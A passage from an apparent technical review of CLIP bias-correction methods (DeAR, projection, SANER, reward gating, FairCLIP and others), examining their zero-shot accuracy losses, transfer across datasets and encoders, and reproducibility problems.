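The trained methods score 2 to 5 points higher than the best edit on the worst group, and their average accuracy is also higher. The linear probe again comes within a point of the contrastive adapter. SegDebias is also less practical than projection, because it must reprocess every photograph for each new set of classes, while projection works on embeddings that a photo service has already stored.

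## What correction costs in zero-shot accuracy

Papers on debiasing CLIP often report that their method hardly affects accuracy, but they measure accuracy in different ways. Some report average accuracy on the task where they corrected bias, such as classifying hair colour. Others measure accuracy on unrelated tasks, most often ImageNet. A few test whether CLIP can still answer queries that name a group, such as "a photo of a female doctor".

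An adapter can pass one of these tests and fail another. Training labels can raise a hair classifier's average accuracy even as its adapter makes the embeddings useless for recognizing cars and dogs. Almost none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes depend on a person's gender, so a correction can stop CLIP from distinguishing men from women without changing its ImageNet accuracy.

The table lists the main accuracy tests for each kind of method.

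| Method | Corrected task | Unrelated tasks | Queries that name a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and adapters for one task | Hair colour, cheekbones | – | – |
| DeAR | – | ImageNet, CIFAR, facial emotion, video | CIFAR-100 classes for people |
| Joint correction | – | ImageNet, Flickr captions | – |
| SANER | – | ImageNet | Generated images |
| Lian's exact solution | Hair colour, occupations, captions of people | – | Generated images |
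| Reward gating | – | ImageNet, Flickr captions | Image search on FACET |

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* measures zero-shot accuracy on the same FACET occupations it uses to measure fairness. That suits a developer who wants to label occupations, but every image shows a person, so the test can't show whether accuracy fell on images of other things.

### DeAR's losses

Seth and colleagues tested DeAR on a wide range of unrelated tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder.

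| Test | CLIP | DeAR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.08 | 55.84 | −2.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.93 | 60.08 | −2.85 |
| Facial emotion (FER2013) | 43.83 | 39.60 | −4.23 |
| Actions in video (UCF-101) | 57.65 | 55.77 | −1.88 |

On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a loss of 2.24 points means about 1,100 more mistakes. The loss was almost the same with ViT-B/16, at 2.28 points. With ViT-L/14, the paper reports that accuracy fell from 71.22% to 66.43%. That is a loss of 4.79 points, but the paper prints the difference as 2.24, so one of these numbers must be wrong.

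The largest loss in the table is on photographs of faces, the kind of image DeAR trained on, probably because some of the features that indicate emotion also indicate demographic group. Lian and colleagues note that smiling faces on the web are more often female-looking, so removing signs of gender may also remove some of the evidence for "happy".

On CIFAR-100, Seth and colleagues found higher error rates only for classes of people, including the 26-point rise for "man", and they take this as a sign that the correction works as intended. But if they used ViT-B/32 for this comparison, those classes probably don't explain the whole loss of 2.85 points. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally large classes, so the changes in error rate must add up to 285 points. "Man" accounts for 26 of them, so the error rates for the other four classes of people (baby, boy, girl and woman) would have to rise by an average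 of about 65 points. It is more likely that error rates also rose for some classes of objects or animals.

Seth and colleagues also tried a separate matrix for each attribute, applying the matrices one after another. ImageNet accuracy fell by 13.65 points to 44.43%. Race skew was only slightly lower than with the single matrix (0.161 instead of 0.167), and gender skew was higher. The single matrix has one closeness penalty that limits its total change to the embedding, whereas small changes from separate matrices can add up to a large one.

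### Why closeness on faces may not protect other images

DeAR's closeness penalty is the average length of the subtracted part, R · u, over FairFace images, so it constrains R only in directions that embeddings of faces occupy.

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, and the third is zero for every face. Let R have one nonzero entry, 0.9, which multiplies the third coordinate. R · u is then zero for every face, and so is the penalty. But subtracting R · u changes the embedding of a dog photograph from (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0.6, 0, 0.08). If the "dog" prompt is (0, 0, 1) and the "person" prompt is (1, 0, 0), the photograph's cosine with "dog" falls from 0.80 to 0.13 and its cosine with "person" rises from 0.60 to 0.99, so the classifier now labels the dog a person.

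Real face embeddings probably vary at least slightly in every direction. Seth and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss, so nothing in training should push R toward a large entry like this one. Still, the penalty gives little protection in directions where faces vary little and other photographs vary a lot.

However, training on faces does not always cause a large loss. Zhang and colleagues also fitted their joint correction to FairFace, and with ViT-B/16 it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.26 points, from 68.31% to 68.05%. Retraining DeAR with general photographs in the penalty would show how much of its loss comes from the choice of images.

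These two studies also start from different ImageNet accuracies for uncorrected ViT-B/32, 58.08% in one and 63.39% in the other, probably because they used different prompts. This gap is larger than most of the accuracy losses from correction, so only losses measured within the same study are comparable.

### How much similarity a correction must give up

Lian and colleagues worked out the smallest change to an embedding that achieves a given reduction in bias. Their attribute directions are differences between prompt embeddings, such as "a photo of a female doctor" minus "a photo of a male doctor", so the shared meaning, "doctor", largely cancels out. A language model writes several versions of each prompt, and the method averages their embeddings.

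Suppose an embedding e of length 1 has a component of length a along the attribute directions and a remainder of length b, so that a² + b² = 1. If a = 0.3, then b = √0.91, or about 0.954. Full projection deletes the attribute component and leaves a vector of length 0.954, whose cosine similarity with e is also 0.954. The similarity loss, defined as 1 minus this cosine, is 0.046.

A partial correction keeps an attribute component of length α, somewhere between 0 and a. The best way to do this is to keep both parts of e pointing in their original directions and change only their lengths. The similarity loss is then

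V(α) = 1 − α · a − √(1 − α²) · b

As α falls from 0.3 to 0, V rises from 0 to 0.046. Every reduction in the attribute component therefore lowers the similarity, and no other unit-length embedding has both a smaller attribute component and a higher similarity.

The developer still has to choose α. Lian and colleagues divide each quantity by its maximum and choose the point where the two are equal:

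α / a = V(α) / (1 − b)

This choice minimises the larger of the two, which is a cautious rule when nobody has said whether fairness or similarity matters more. The equation has an exact solution, so the method needs no training. For a = 0.3, it gives:

| Correction | Attribute component left | Similarity loss | Largest possible change in an image-text cosine, according to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
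| None | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate solution | 0.116 | 0.018 | 0.38 |
| Full projection | 0 | 0.046 | 0.61 |

The intermediate solution leaves about 39% of the attribute component and causes about 39% of the similarity loss that full projection does, almost regardless of the embedding. When the component is small, V(α) is close to (a − α)²/2, so the remaining share x satisfies x = (1 − x)², which gives 38%. Even at a = 0.6, the share is only 40%.

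The method therefore preserves zero-shot accuracy partly by leaving much of the attribute in place. As with DeAR, a new linear probe could learn larger weights for the shrunken component. The method reduces the attribute's influence more in zero-shot classification, where it corrects both the image and the prompt. If there is one attribute direction and the image and prompt each have a component of 0.3 along it, the attribute's contribution to their cosine falls from 0.3² to 0.116², or by about 85%.

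### Why the bound does not cover accuracy

The last column of the table comes from a simple argument. The cosine between an image and a text can change by no more than the distance the image embedding moves plus the distance the text embedding moves. If e₁ and e₂ are the original embeddings and u₁ and u₂ the corrected ones, then

|u₁ · u₂ − e₁ · e₂| ≤ √(2V₁) + √(2V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the similarity losses for the image and the text. With a loss of 0.018 on each side, the bound is about 0.38.

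With a bound of 0.38, almost any zero-shot label could change, because labels depend on much smaller differences in cosine similarity. In an earlier example, "nurse" and "doctor" differed by only 0.005.

The actual changes are usually smaller than the bound. For example, suppose full projection removes one attribute direction, the image and text embeddings each have a component of magnitude 0.3 along it, and their remaining parts have a cosine of 0.25. The image-text cosine then falls by 0.07 if the two components point the same way and rises by 0.11 if they point in opposite directions. Changes of this size can alter many predicted labels, but if the cosines for all classes rose by 0.11, no label would change. Accuracy depends on how the changes differ between classes, which the bound does not measure.

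Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns similarity and does not extend to scores such as recall or F1, which penalizes both missing true members of a class and including others. The measured losses were still small. With ViT-L/14, average F1 on FACET occupations fell from 70.8 to 70.7, while rival methods scored between 68.6 and 69.8. With ResNet-50, it fell from 59.2 to 58.6, and the rivals scored no more than 50.8. The occupation test covers only 18 of FACET's 52 classes because the team dropped those with fewer than 1,000 images.

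Retrieval accuracy fell more on one dataset. Recall@5 is the share of captions whose own photograph appears among the first five results. With ViT-L/14, Recall@5 fell from 83.8% to 81.1% on captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and from 91.0% to 90.4% on Flickr30K. Plain projection of the text reduced it much further, to 74.5% on COCO and 84.4% on Flickr30K.

### Over-debiasing

Zhang and colleagues call it "over-debiasing" when a correction reduces social bias but damages CLIP's ability to match images with texts. They corrected gender bias with three methods and measured ImageNet accuracy and recall@5 for Flickr photographs.

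| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, Flickr | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-B/32, Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.31 | 85.5 | 63.39 | 83.5 |
| CLIP-clip | 68.00 | 83.0 | 59.62 | 76.2 |
| Calibrated projection | 65.07 | 86.1 | 60.37 | 82.4 |
| Joint correction | 68.05 | 84.3 | 62.52 | 82.9 |

Correction lowers zero-shot accuracy by amounts that vary with the method, encoder and task. CLIP-clip, which deletes coordinates, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points with one encoder and 3.8 with the other. Calibrated projection lowered it by about 3 points with both, but slightly improved Flickr retrieval with ViT-B/16. The joint correction lowered ImageNet accuracy the least overall. Zhang and colleagues describe its losses as less than one point, but Flickr retrieval fell by 1.2 points with ViT-B/16.

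They attribute over-debiasing to unbalanced correction, which in their view includes deleting the same coordinates from images and texts, as CLIP-clip does. Their experiments modestly support this explanation. ImageNet accuracy was 67.84% when they trained the joint correction without the loss that aligns the two sides, and 68.05% with it.

For plain projection, imbalance can't be the cause of wrong labels. If Π is the projection matrix, u an image embedding and t a prompt embedding, then

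(Πu) · (Πt) = u · (Πt)

Once the prompts are projected, projecting the image embedding too scales its cosine with every class by the same factor, so the predicted labels stay the same. Any loss in accuracy must therefore come from what the projection deletes. This equivalence is not exact for calibrated projection, the version in the table, so projecting only the prompts may contribute to the loss there.

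Zhang and colleagues also propose a combined score, ABLE, which is the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and e^(−MaxSkew). This score can hide large losses in accuracy. Uncorrected ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 68.31% and a gender skew of 0.218, which gives an ABLE score of 73.9%. A method that eliminated the skew but lowered accuracy to 58.6% would get the same score. A developer who needs general accuracy should look at accuracy and skew separately.

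### Correcting only the texts that need it

SANER, the text correction by Hirota and colleagues, instead changes a query only if it needs correction. Its network processes every text, so it has to learn in training which ones to leave alone. One loss keeps the corrected embedding of each original caption, with any gender word left in, close to the uncorrected one. Another keeps captions matched with their photographs.

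The two protective losses prevent most of the drop in accuracy that correction would otherwise cause. With ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy was 65.4% before correction and 65.2% after correction with both losses. It was 64.2% or 63.0% with only one of them, and 58.8% with neither. All 170,624 training captions mentioned people, so a correction can preserve accuracy on objects without training on captions that describe only objects.

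Hirota and colleagues left projection out of their ImageNet test because prompts such as "a photo of a car" do not mention people. Zhang and colleagues applied calibrated projection to those prompts, and accuracy fell by about 3 points. The loss depends on which prompts a developer chooses to project. Projecting only prompts about people does not reduce accuracy on ImageNet classes unrelated to people.

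Hirota and colleagues tested queries that name a gender by putting corrected text encoders into Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and asking people to check the images. With projection, the generator produced the requested gender for 58% of the female prompts and 79% of the male ones. With SANER, it did so for all of them, as it had before correction. Lian and colleagues ran a harder test, using five prompts that the original generator handled poorly. The generator followed the gender word 75.4% of the time without correction, 74.6% with their method and 53.4% with projection. Guessing would give 50%, so projection had removed almost all of the gender word's effect on these prompts. Tests with image generators cover only corrections to text.

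### The ImageNet gain from reward gating

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* reports that correction can raise accuracy. With ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy went from 68.31% to 70.38% while gender skew fell. The method adapts an encoder separately for each query:

1. Find the candidate most similar to the query. For an image search, the candidates are photographs; for classification, they are class prompts.
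2. Compare this similarity with the candidate's average similarity to a set of demographic examples. If the difference is less than 0.02, turn on a fairness term.
3. Select the 10 most similar candidates, or 1,024 if the fairness term is on.
4. Give each candidate a reward based on its similarity to the query according to a fixed CLIP ViT-L/14 model. If the fairness term is on, subtract a penalty for candidates from over-represented groups.
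5. Update the encoder that processes the query for 3 steps, or 10 if the fairness term is on. Restore the original weights before the next query.

On ImageNet the query is a photograph, so the method briefly retrains the image encoder for each one. The next table shows how much the gain depends on the model that supplies the reward.

| Encoder | No adaptation | Reward from ViT-L/14 | Reward from a model of the same size |
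|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 68.31 | 70.38 | 68.74 |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.39 | 69.76 | 64.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.55 | 75.67 | 75.67 |

Most of the improvement disappears without the larger model. ViT-L/14 scores 75.55% by itself, and calculating the reward requires running each photograph through it. A developer who can do that could classify with ViT-L/14 instead and gain another 5 points.

The fairness term was also off for 99.9% of ImageNet queries. In an ablation, the similarity reward alone gave 70.41% accuracy, and the full method gave 70.36%. Turning on the fairness term for every query lowered accuracy to 53.98%. The gain therefore comes from learning from a stronger model and is not evidence that debiasing preserves accuracy. The gate does avoid a loss of about 16 points by not correcting queries about objects.

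The method is slow. A query takes 4.5 milliseconds with ordinary CLIP, 111 with the method's fairness term off and 467 with it on. In image search it adapts only the text encoder, so a photo service could keep its stored image embeddings. In classification it changes the image encoder, so it does not work on stored embeddings or with an encoder whose weights the developer can't access.

The gate separates queries about people from queries about objects fairly well, though a cake decorated with human figurines triggered it. It does not separate gender-neutral queries from those that name a gender, because both resemble the demographic examples. In FACET searches that named a gender, the share of the top ten results with the right gender fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Without the similarity reward, it fell to 53.2%, so the reward, not the gate, preserves most of the user's request.

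## Whether fairness gains hold on other datasets

Developers usually fit a correction on one dataset and use it on another. Four things can change in between:

- Image type: FairFace and UTKFace contain cropped faces, while a photo service stores pictures of whole people in all kinds of settings.
- Group proportions: FairFace is roughly balanced by gender, but a real collection may be three-quarters men.
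- Task: a correction fitted with adjectives may later have to work for occupations.
- Encoder: a correction that suits a small CLIP model may not suit a larger one, or one with different training data.

Most published tests change several of these at once, so they seldom show which change caused a failure. Some also refit the method on the new dataset. That shows whether the method works elsewhere when refitted, but a photo service without demographic labels often can't refit it and needs the already trained correction to work on new data.

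### From cropped faces to whole scenes

Seth and colleagues trained the DeAR adapter on FairFace and tested it on FairFace and PATA, their collection of images of people in scenes. The table gives MaxSkew among the 1,000 most similar images on FairFace and the 100 most similar on PATA.

| Attribute | Captions | FairFace, CLIP | FairFace, DeAR | PATA, CLIP | PATA, DeAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Positive | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
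| Age | Negative | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Race | Positive | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Race | Negative | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gender | Positive | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Gender | Negative | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Skew fell by 26–71% on FairFace but by only 7–25% on PATA. When Seth and colleagues counted every match above their similarity threshold, race skew for positive captions on PATA stayed at 0.16 and gender skew fell from 0.09 to 0.07. With FLAVA, race skew in the top 100 rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.27 for positive captions and from 0.50 to 0.53 for negative ones.

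The design of the test helps to explain why skew starts lower on PATA, but not why DeAR removes a smaller percentage of it. PATA has about 206 images per scene, and its captions are specific to a scene. If Seth and colleagues ranked images within scenes, the top 100 covered about half of an average scene, compared with 9% of FairFace. Half of a scene tends to have a similar mix of people to the whole scene, and in a scene of exactly 100 images the skew has to be zero. PATA also has fewer race and age groups, which lowers the maximum skew.

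DeAR did better in the comparison that Pang, Qiao and colleagues made for CABIN, where it roughly halved gender skew on FACET, about the same reduction as on FairFace. DeAR's effect therefore does not always weaken when the images change from faces to scenes, and the choice of captions and images probably matters a good deal.

### When the new dataset has a different mix of people

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* compares several methods on UTKFace, FairFace and FACET, using labelled examples from either UTKFace or FairFace. The table gives gender skew with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

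| Method | Fitted on | UTKFace | FairFace | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.478 |
| CLIP-clip | UTKFace | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.459 |
| CLIP-clip | FairFace | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.478 |
| Joint correction | UTKFace | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.456 |
| Joint correction | FairFace | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.446 |
| Calibrated projection | Text prompts only | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.460 |
| Reward gating | UTKFace | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.053 |
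| Reward gating | FairFace | 0.030 | 0.082 | 0.114 |

Fairness gains mostly carried over between the two face datasets. When fitted on UTKFace, CLIP-clip lowered skew on FairFace from 0.218 to 0.133, and the joint correction lowered it to 0.101. Fitting on FairFace itself did somewhat better. Calibrated projection lowered skew to 0.161, but it uses no images, so this isn't evidence of transfer between face datasets. The one clear failure was CLIP-clip with the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder. Fitting it on UTKFace raised skew on FairFace from 0.138 to 0.253, and raised skew on UTKFace too.

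On FACET, every method except reward gating left skew at about 0.45 or higher. Group proportions may explain much of this. The paper appears to measure skew against an even split, in which case 0.478 means that about 81% of the top results have the same gender. But FACET itself contains far more men than women. Suppose 75% of the people in it are men. An encoder with no information about gender would then return 75% men on average, a skew of

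ln(0.75 / 0.5) ≈ 0.41

On that assumption, even removing gender completely would lower the skew by only 0.07. The joint correction lowered it by 0.02 to 0.03, which is a partial success, though the table makes it look like a near-total failure.

Reward gating can reach a lower skew because it favours whichever group has too few images among the results. A skew of 0.053 means that about 53% of the results show one gender, which is far from FACET's own mix. The result shows that average embeddings of men's and women's faces remain useful for photographs of whole people, although the choice of face dataset matters. Skew on FACET was 0.114 with FairFace and 0.053 with UTKFace. The method relies on recognising gender, so its lower skew does not show that it removes gender information better than the other methods.

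For age, reward gating barely changed MaxSkew on FACET, from 0.744 to 0.742 with either UTKFace or FairFace as the source. The paper's plausible but untested explanation is that age depends on fine facial details, which distance, low resolution and obstructions hide, while gender also shows in hair and clothing. However, NDKL, which gives the top results more weight, fell for age from 0.367 to 0.330 with UTKFace and 0.265 with FairFace. Contrary to the pattern for most methods, calibrated projection lowered age MaxSkew on FACET to 0.635 but raised it on both face datasets.

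### Two tests on FACET that seem to disagree

Two studies tested bias corrections on zero-shot classification of occupations in FACET. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* found that SFID and DeAR narrowed the gap between men and women, but Lian and colleagues found that SFID and FairerCLIP slightly widened it on their main encoder. The gaps below are in percentage points, and the margins of error come from resampling the test images.

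| Study | Encoder | No correction | SFID | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bias Is a Subspace* | ViT-B/32 | 11.60 ± 0.93 | 10.15 ± 0.85 | DeAR, 10.37 ± 0.72 |
| *Bias Is a Subspace* | ResNet-50 | 11.08 ± 0.90 | 9.63 ± 0.86 | DeAR, 10.04 ± 0.80 |
| Lian and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 8.9 ± 0.2 | 9.3 ± 0.4 | FairerCLIP, 9.2 ± 0.2 |
| Lian and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 9.3 ± 0.6 | 9.4 ± 0.4 | FairerCLIP, 8.9 ± 0.6 |

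Differences in the fitting data or the encoder probably do not explain the disagreement. Both papers describe SFID as relying on faces from FairFace or similar datasets, and both used a ResNet-50, yet SFID reduced the gap by 13% in one and not at all in the other.

*Bias Is a Subspace* reports a demographic parity gap averaged over 52 occupations, and Lian and colleagues report an equal opportunity gap averaged over 18, but the two measures may be similar. The published parity gaps are around 11 points, which is too large for the parity formula. Each person gets one predicted occupation, so the predicted shares add up to 100% for each gender, and the 52 differences can total at most 200 points. Their average therefore can't exceed 200/52, or about 3.8 points. The paper also describes bias in this task as a difference in accuracy between groups within a class. Its figures may therefore be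 gaps in recognition rates, much like those of Lian and colleagues.

The number of occupations could matter more. Small classes, which Lian and colleagues left out, inflate an average of absolute gaps. If an occupation has 20 women and 200 men, and the classifier has a 50% chance of recognising each person correctly, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points. A correction that changes a few labels in such classes can change the overall average without making the classifier fairer.

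In both studies, the margins of error with and without correction overlap. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because each study resampled the same images for every method, and the difference between two methods may be more stable than either figure alone. In *Bias Is a Subspace*, all five corrections lowered the gap with all three models, which is some evidence of a real effect. In Lian and colleagues' results, the increases of 0.3 and 0.4 points are too small to show that SFID and FairerCLIP do harm. Together, the two tests support a small fairness gain at best.

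### Faces again, and ordinary photographs

Lian and colleagues attribute the weak results on FACET to fitting on faces. Their test on CelebA hair colour allows a comparison because it uses face photographs. They divided people into four groups by gender and age and measured the gaps in recognition rates between them in percentage points.

| Method | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, largest | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, largest |
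|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.1 | 45.0 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| SFID | 23.9 | 41.6 | 14.6 | 24.9 |
| FairerCLIP | 24.0 | 41.4 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Projection of prompts | 26.0 | 42.1 | 14.6 | 24.4 |
| Lian's exact solution | 23.6 | 40.1 | 11.5 | 21.8 |

SFID and FairerCLIP did better here than on FACET, though most of the gap remained. The averages fell much less than the largest gaps. With only two classes, the gap in the other class is twice the average minus the largest gap, provided that both columns compare the best- and worst-recognised groups. With ResNet-50, FairerCLIP reduced the largest gap from 30.0 to 21.4 points, but the gap in the other class grew from 0.6 points (2 × 15.3 − 30.0) to 7.0 points (2 × 14.2 − 21.4).

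Fitting the methods on face images can't fully explain the results on FACET. Plain and calibrated projection use no face images, yet with ViT-L/14 they left FACET's average gap at 9.0 and 9.2 points, no better than SFID or FairerCLIP. The task changed as well as the images. FairerCLIP normally preserves information about a particular set of classes, and classifying occupations requires different information from classifying hair colours.

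Results are more encouraging for image search. Using ViT-L/14 on Flickr30K, a set of everyday photographs, Lian and colleagues found that gender skew fell from 0.203 to 0.136 with SFID, 0.122 with FairerCLIP and 0.117 with CLIP-clip, although all three methods need labelled images of people for fitting. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* also found that SFID reduced skew on Flickr30K, but by an amount that depended on the encoder: from 0.172 to 0.074 with ViT-B/32, and only from 0.188 to 0.141 with ResNet-50. The standard deviations were between 0.06 and 0.10.

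It makes sense for search to benefit more than classification, because weakening the gender component of an embedding directly reduces gender's effect on the results of a gender-neutral query. A gap in recognition rates can also arise because one group's images are harder to classify, and removing gender doesn't fix that.

On COCO, the results for combinations of gender and skin tone are harder to interpret because Lian and colleagues retrieved 1,000 results from 1,368 image-text pairs. No group could be over-represented by a factor of more than 1.368, which caps the skew at 0.31. SFID lowered the skew from 0.134 to 0.132, and FairerCLIP lowered it to 0.102.

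### Gender moves within the embedding

One reason for poor transfer is that the encoder can represent the same attribute differently in different kinds of photographs. A cropped face shows gender through facial hair or make-up, while a full scene also shows clothing and build. To test whether this affects SFID, *Bias Is a Subspace* trained separate random forests to predict gender from 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings of FairFace and FACET images, then compared the coordinates that contributed most to each forest's predictions.

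| Coordinates selected per dataset | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 40 | 19.5 |

If a developer chooses 100 coordinates for SFID using FairFace, 60 of the 100 most informative coordinates on FACET remain unchanged. The overlap of 40 coordinates is still well above chance.

Comparing two samples from the same dataset would show how much of the mismatch is noise, but the study did not do this. Many coordinates carry similar amounts of information about gender, so two random forests could rank them differently even on similar images. SFID hardly lowered a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender even on FairFace, where the coordinates matched, so drift can't be its main weakness as a way to hide gender.

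Projection has a similar problem with directions. Let c be the cosine between the direction that a developer removes and the direction that separates the groups' averages in the new dataset. The share of that separation left after projection is

√(1 − c²)

At c = 0.9, 44% of the separation remains, and at c = 0.6, 80% remains. Removing several directions helps if together they cover the new one. SPD therefore deletes a set of directions instead of coordinates. The study evaluated SPD by its results on FACET and Flickr30K, and did not measure how far these directions rotate between datasets. Any advantage in transfer over SFID was small. With ViT-B/32, SPD's gap on FACET was 9.94 points, compared with 10.15 for SFID, and its skew on Flickr30K was 0.070, compared with 0.074.

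### The same correction on other encoders

Al Sahili and colleagues applied calibrated projection to six CLIP models and measured the relative gap between groups in how often each model labelled people as criminals. A value of 1 means one group gets the label twice as often as another. Each cell gives the gap before and after correction.

| Encoder | Training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
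|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400M | 1.19 → 0.11 | 1.09 → 0.16 | 1.81 → 2.95 | 3.59 → 1.21 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400M | 0.23 → 1.09 | 0.20 → 3.47 | 5.28 → 0.98 | 1.54 → 4.76 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400M | 0.45 → 0.47 | 1.86 → 0.75 | 1.64 → 1.75 | 0.69 → 0.94 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400M | 2.18 → 0.12 | 3.10 → 0.21 | 2.76 → 4.31 | 2.18 → 2.53 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2B | 1.07 → 0.59 | 1.98 → 0.07 | 1.30 → 1.95 | 1.34 → 2.43 |
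| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2B | 2.65 → 0.79 | 1.24 → 0.16 | 4.02 → 6.84 | 4.64 → 3.48 |

On both test sets, the correction nearly closed the gender gap for the small encoder trained on OpenAI's data but greatly widened it for the large one. With LAION data, it narrowed the gender gap in seven of eight cases but widened the race gap in seven of eight. A developer who tested only the small OpenAI encoder, and only for gender, would see a large improvement and miss the gaps that widened.

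The relative gaps also don't show how much more common harmful labels became. On FairFace, the small OpenAI encoder labelled 8% of people as criminals before correction and 28% after. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the gender gap shrank from about 6 percentage points to 3, but both groups became much more likely to get the label. For the large encoder, the rate rose from 13% to 30% and the gap grew from about 3 points to 21.

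Al Sahili and colleagues suggest that the results vary because of differences in the training data and in the geometry of the embeddings. Some of the variation may have a simpler cause, a mismatch between the correction matrix and the encoders. They report using the calibrated matrix released with the original method. If that matrix came from OpenAI's encoders, it would not suit the LAION ones, because the same coordinates have different meanings in separately trained encoders. Corrections need to be refitted for each encoder, even when the embeddings have the same length.

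The effects of two other text corrections, tested only on the LAION models, changed direction between datasets. SANER narrowed the race gap for all four encoders on FairFace but widened it for three of them on PATA. Berg and colleagues' learned tokens narrowed the gender gap for all four encoders on PATA but widened it for three on FairFace, even though the tokens' training used FairFace. The ratios used to measure these gaps are unstable when few people get the label, so some of the reversals may be noise.

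### Evidence from medical images

Research on medical CLIP models has tested transfer more explicitly. Its results are a reason for caution about fairness gains in general, but its methods retrain the encoder, so it does not directly test adapters on a frozen one.

The best-known method is FairCLIP, which is unrelated to FairerCLIP. It fine-tunes CLIP on eye scans and clinical notes, and adds a penalty when the similarity between scans and their notes is distributed differently in one demographic group than in the whole set. The penalty uses the Sinkhorn distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another.

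Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the FairCLIP experiments and found that the official code did not match the published method. It calculated the similarities differently and used the test set to choose the final model. They corrected the model selection and trained each version three times. The table gives results for diagnosing glaucoma with a ViT-B/16 encoder. Each row uses a FairCLIP model trained for that row's attribute.

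| Attribute | Parity gap, ordinary fine-tuning | Parity gap, FairCLIP | AUROC, ordinary fine-tuning | AUROC, FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.75 ± 5.72 | 11.77 ± 6.82 | 70.14 ± 1.63 | 66.34 ± 1.60 |
| Gender | 2.97 ± 3.08 | 5.69 ± 1.23 | 70.14 ± 1.63 | 65.69 ± 1.98 |
| Ethnicity | 11.36 ± 4.85 | 5.53 ± 5.50 | 70.14 ± 1.63 | 65.33 ± 4.15 |
| Language | 7.35 ± 6.05 | 5.25 ± 5.04 | 70.14 ± 1.63 | 64.23 ± 1.60 |

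The variation between runs is as large as most of the differences between methods, so a single run could easily have suggested that FairCLIP works. The model trained for language had a smaller average parity gap for race (6.77) than the model trained for race. The minority groups for ethnicity and language are also small, since the largest ethnic group makes up 95.8% of the dataset and the largest language group 97.3%.

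FairCLIP did reduce the Sinkhorn distance, which its penalty targets. The average for Black patients was about 12,200 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31 after FairCLIP training for race. But matching scans with their notes more equally across groups did not lead to equal performance on the different task of choosing between two prompts about glaucoma. A new implementation that followed the published description did not reliably improve fairness or accuracy either.

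Bakker and colleagues also refitted FairCLIP on 11,000 FairFace images and tested it on classifying gender. The parity gap between races was 22.4 points, compared with 22.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

*AdFair-CLIP* reports better results for FairCLIP on chest X-rays, but a decline under transfer. It averages the percentage improvement over ordinary CLIP across five fairness measures. The transfer test used an encoder trained on MIMIC-CXR instead of CheXpert Plus, and replaced the prompts with a linear classifier trained on 10% of CheXpert Plus's labelled training data. The paper also reports results for a linear classifier without the change of dataset, which separates the effects of the two changes.

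| Method and attribute | Zero-shot | Linear classifier, same dataset | Linear classifier, encoder from MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairCLIP, race | 33.8% | 27.1% | 14.1% |
| FairCLIP, gender | 25.4% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| AdFair-CLIP, race | 54.3% | 44.1% | 31.9% |
| AdFair-CLIP, gender | 45.4% | 36.2% | 32.2% |

About a third of the decline in FairCLIP's improvement for race came with the new classifier and two-thirds with the new dataset. For gender, the new dataset did not reduce FairCLIP's improvement. The test set has only 450 images, or about 30 per disease and racial group if they are evenly divided, so differences of a few points are not reliable.

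Berg and colleagues' learned tokens improved racial fairness by 36.9% in zero-shot use. The paper leaves the tokens out of both tests that use a linear classifier, which a text correction can't affect.
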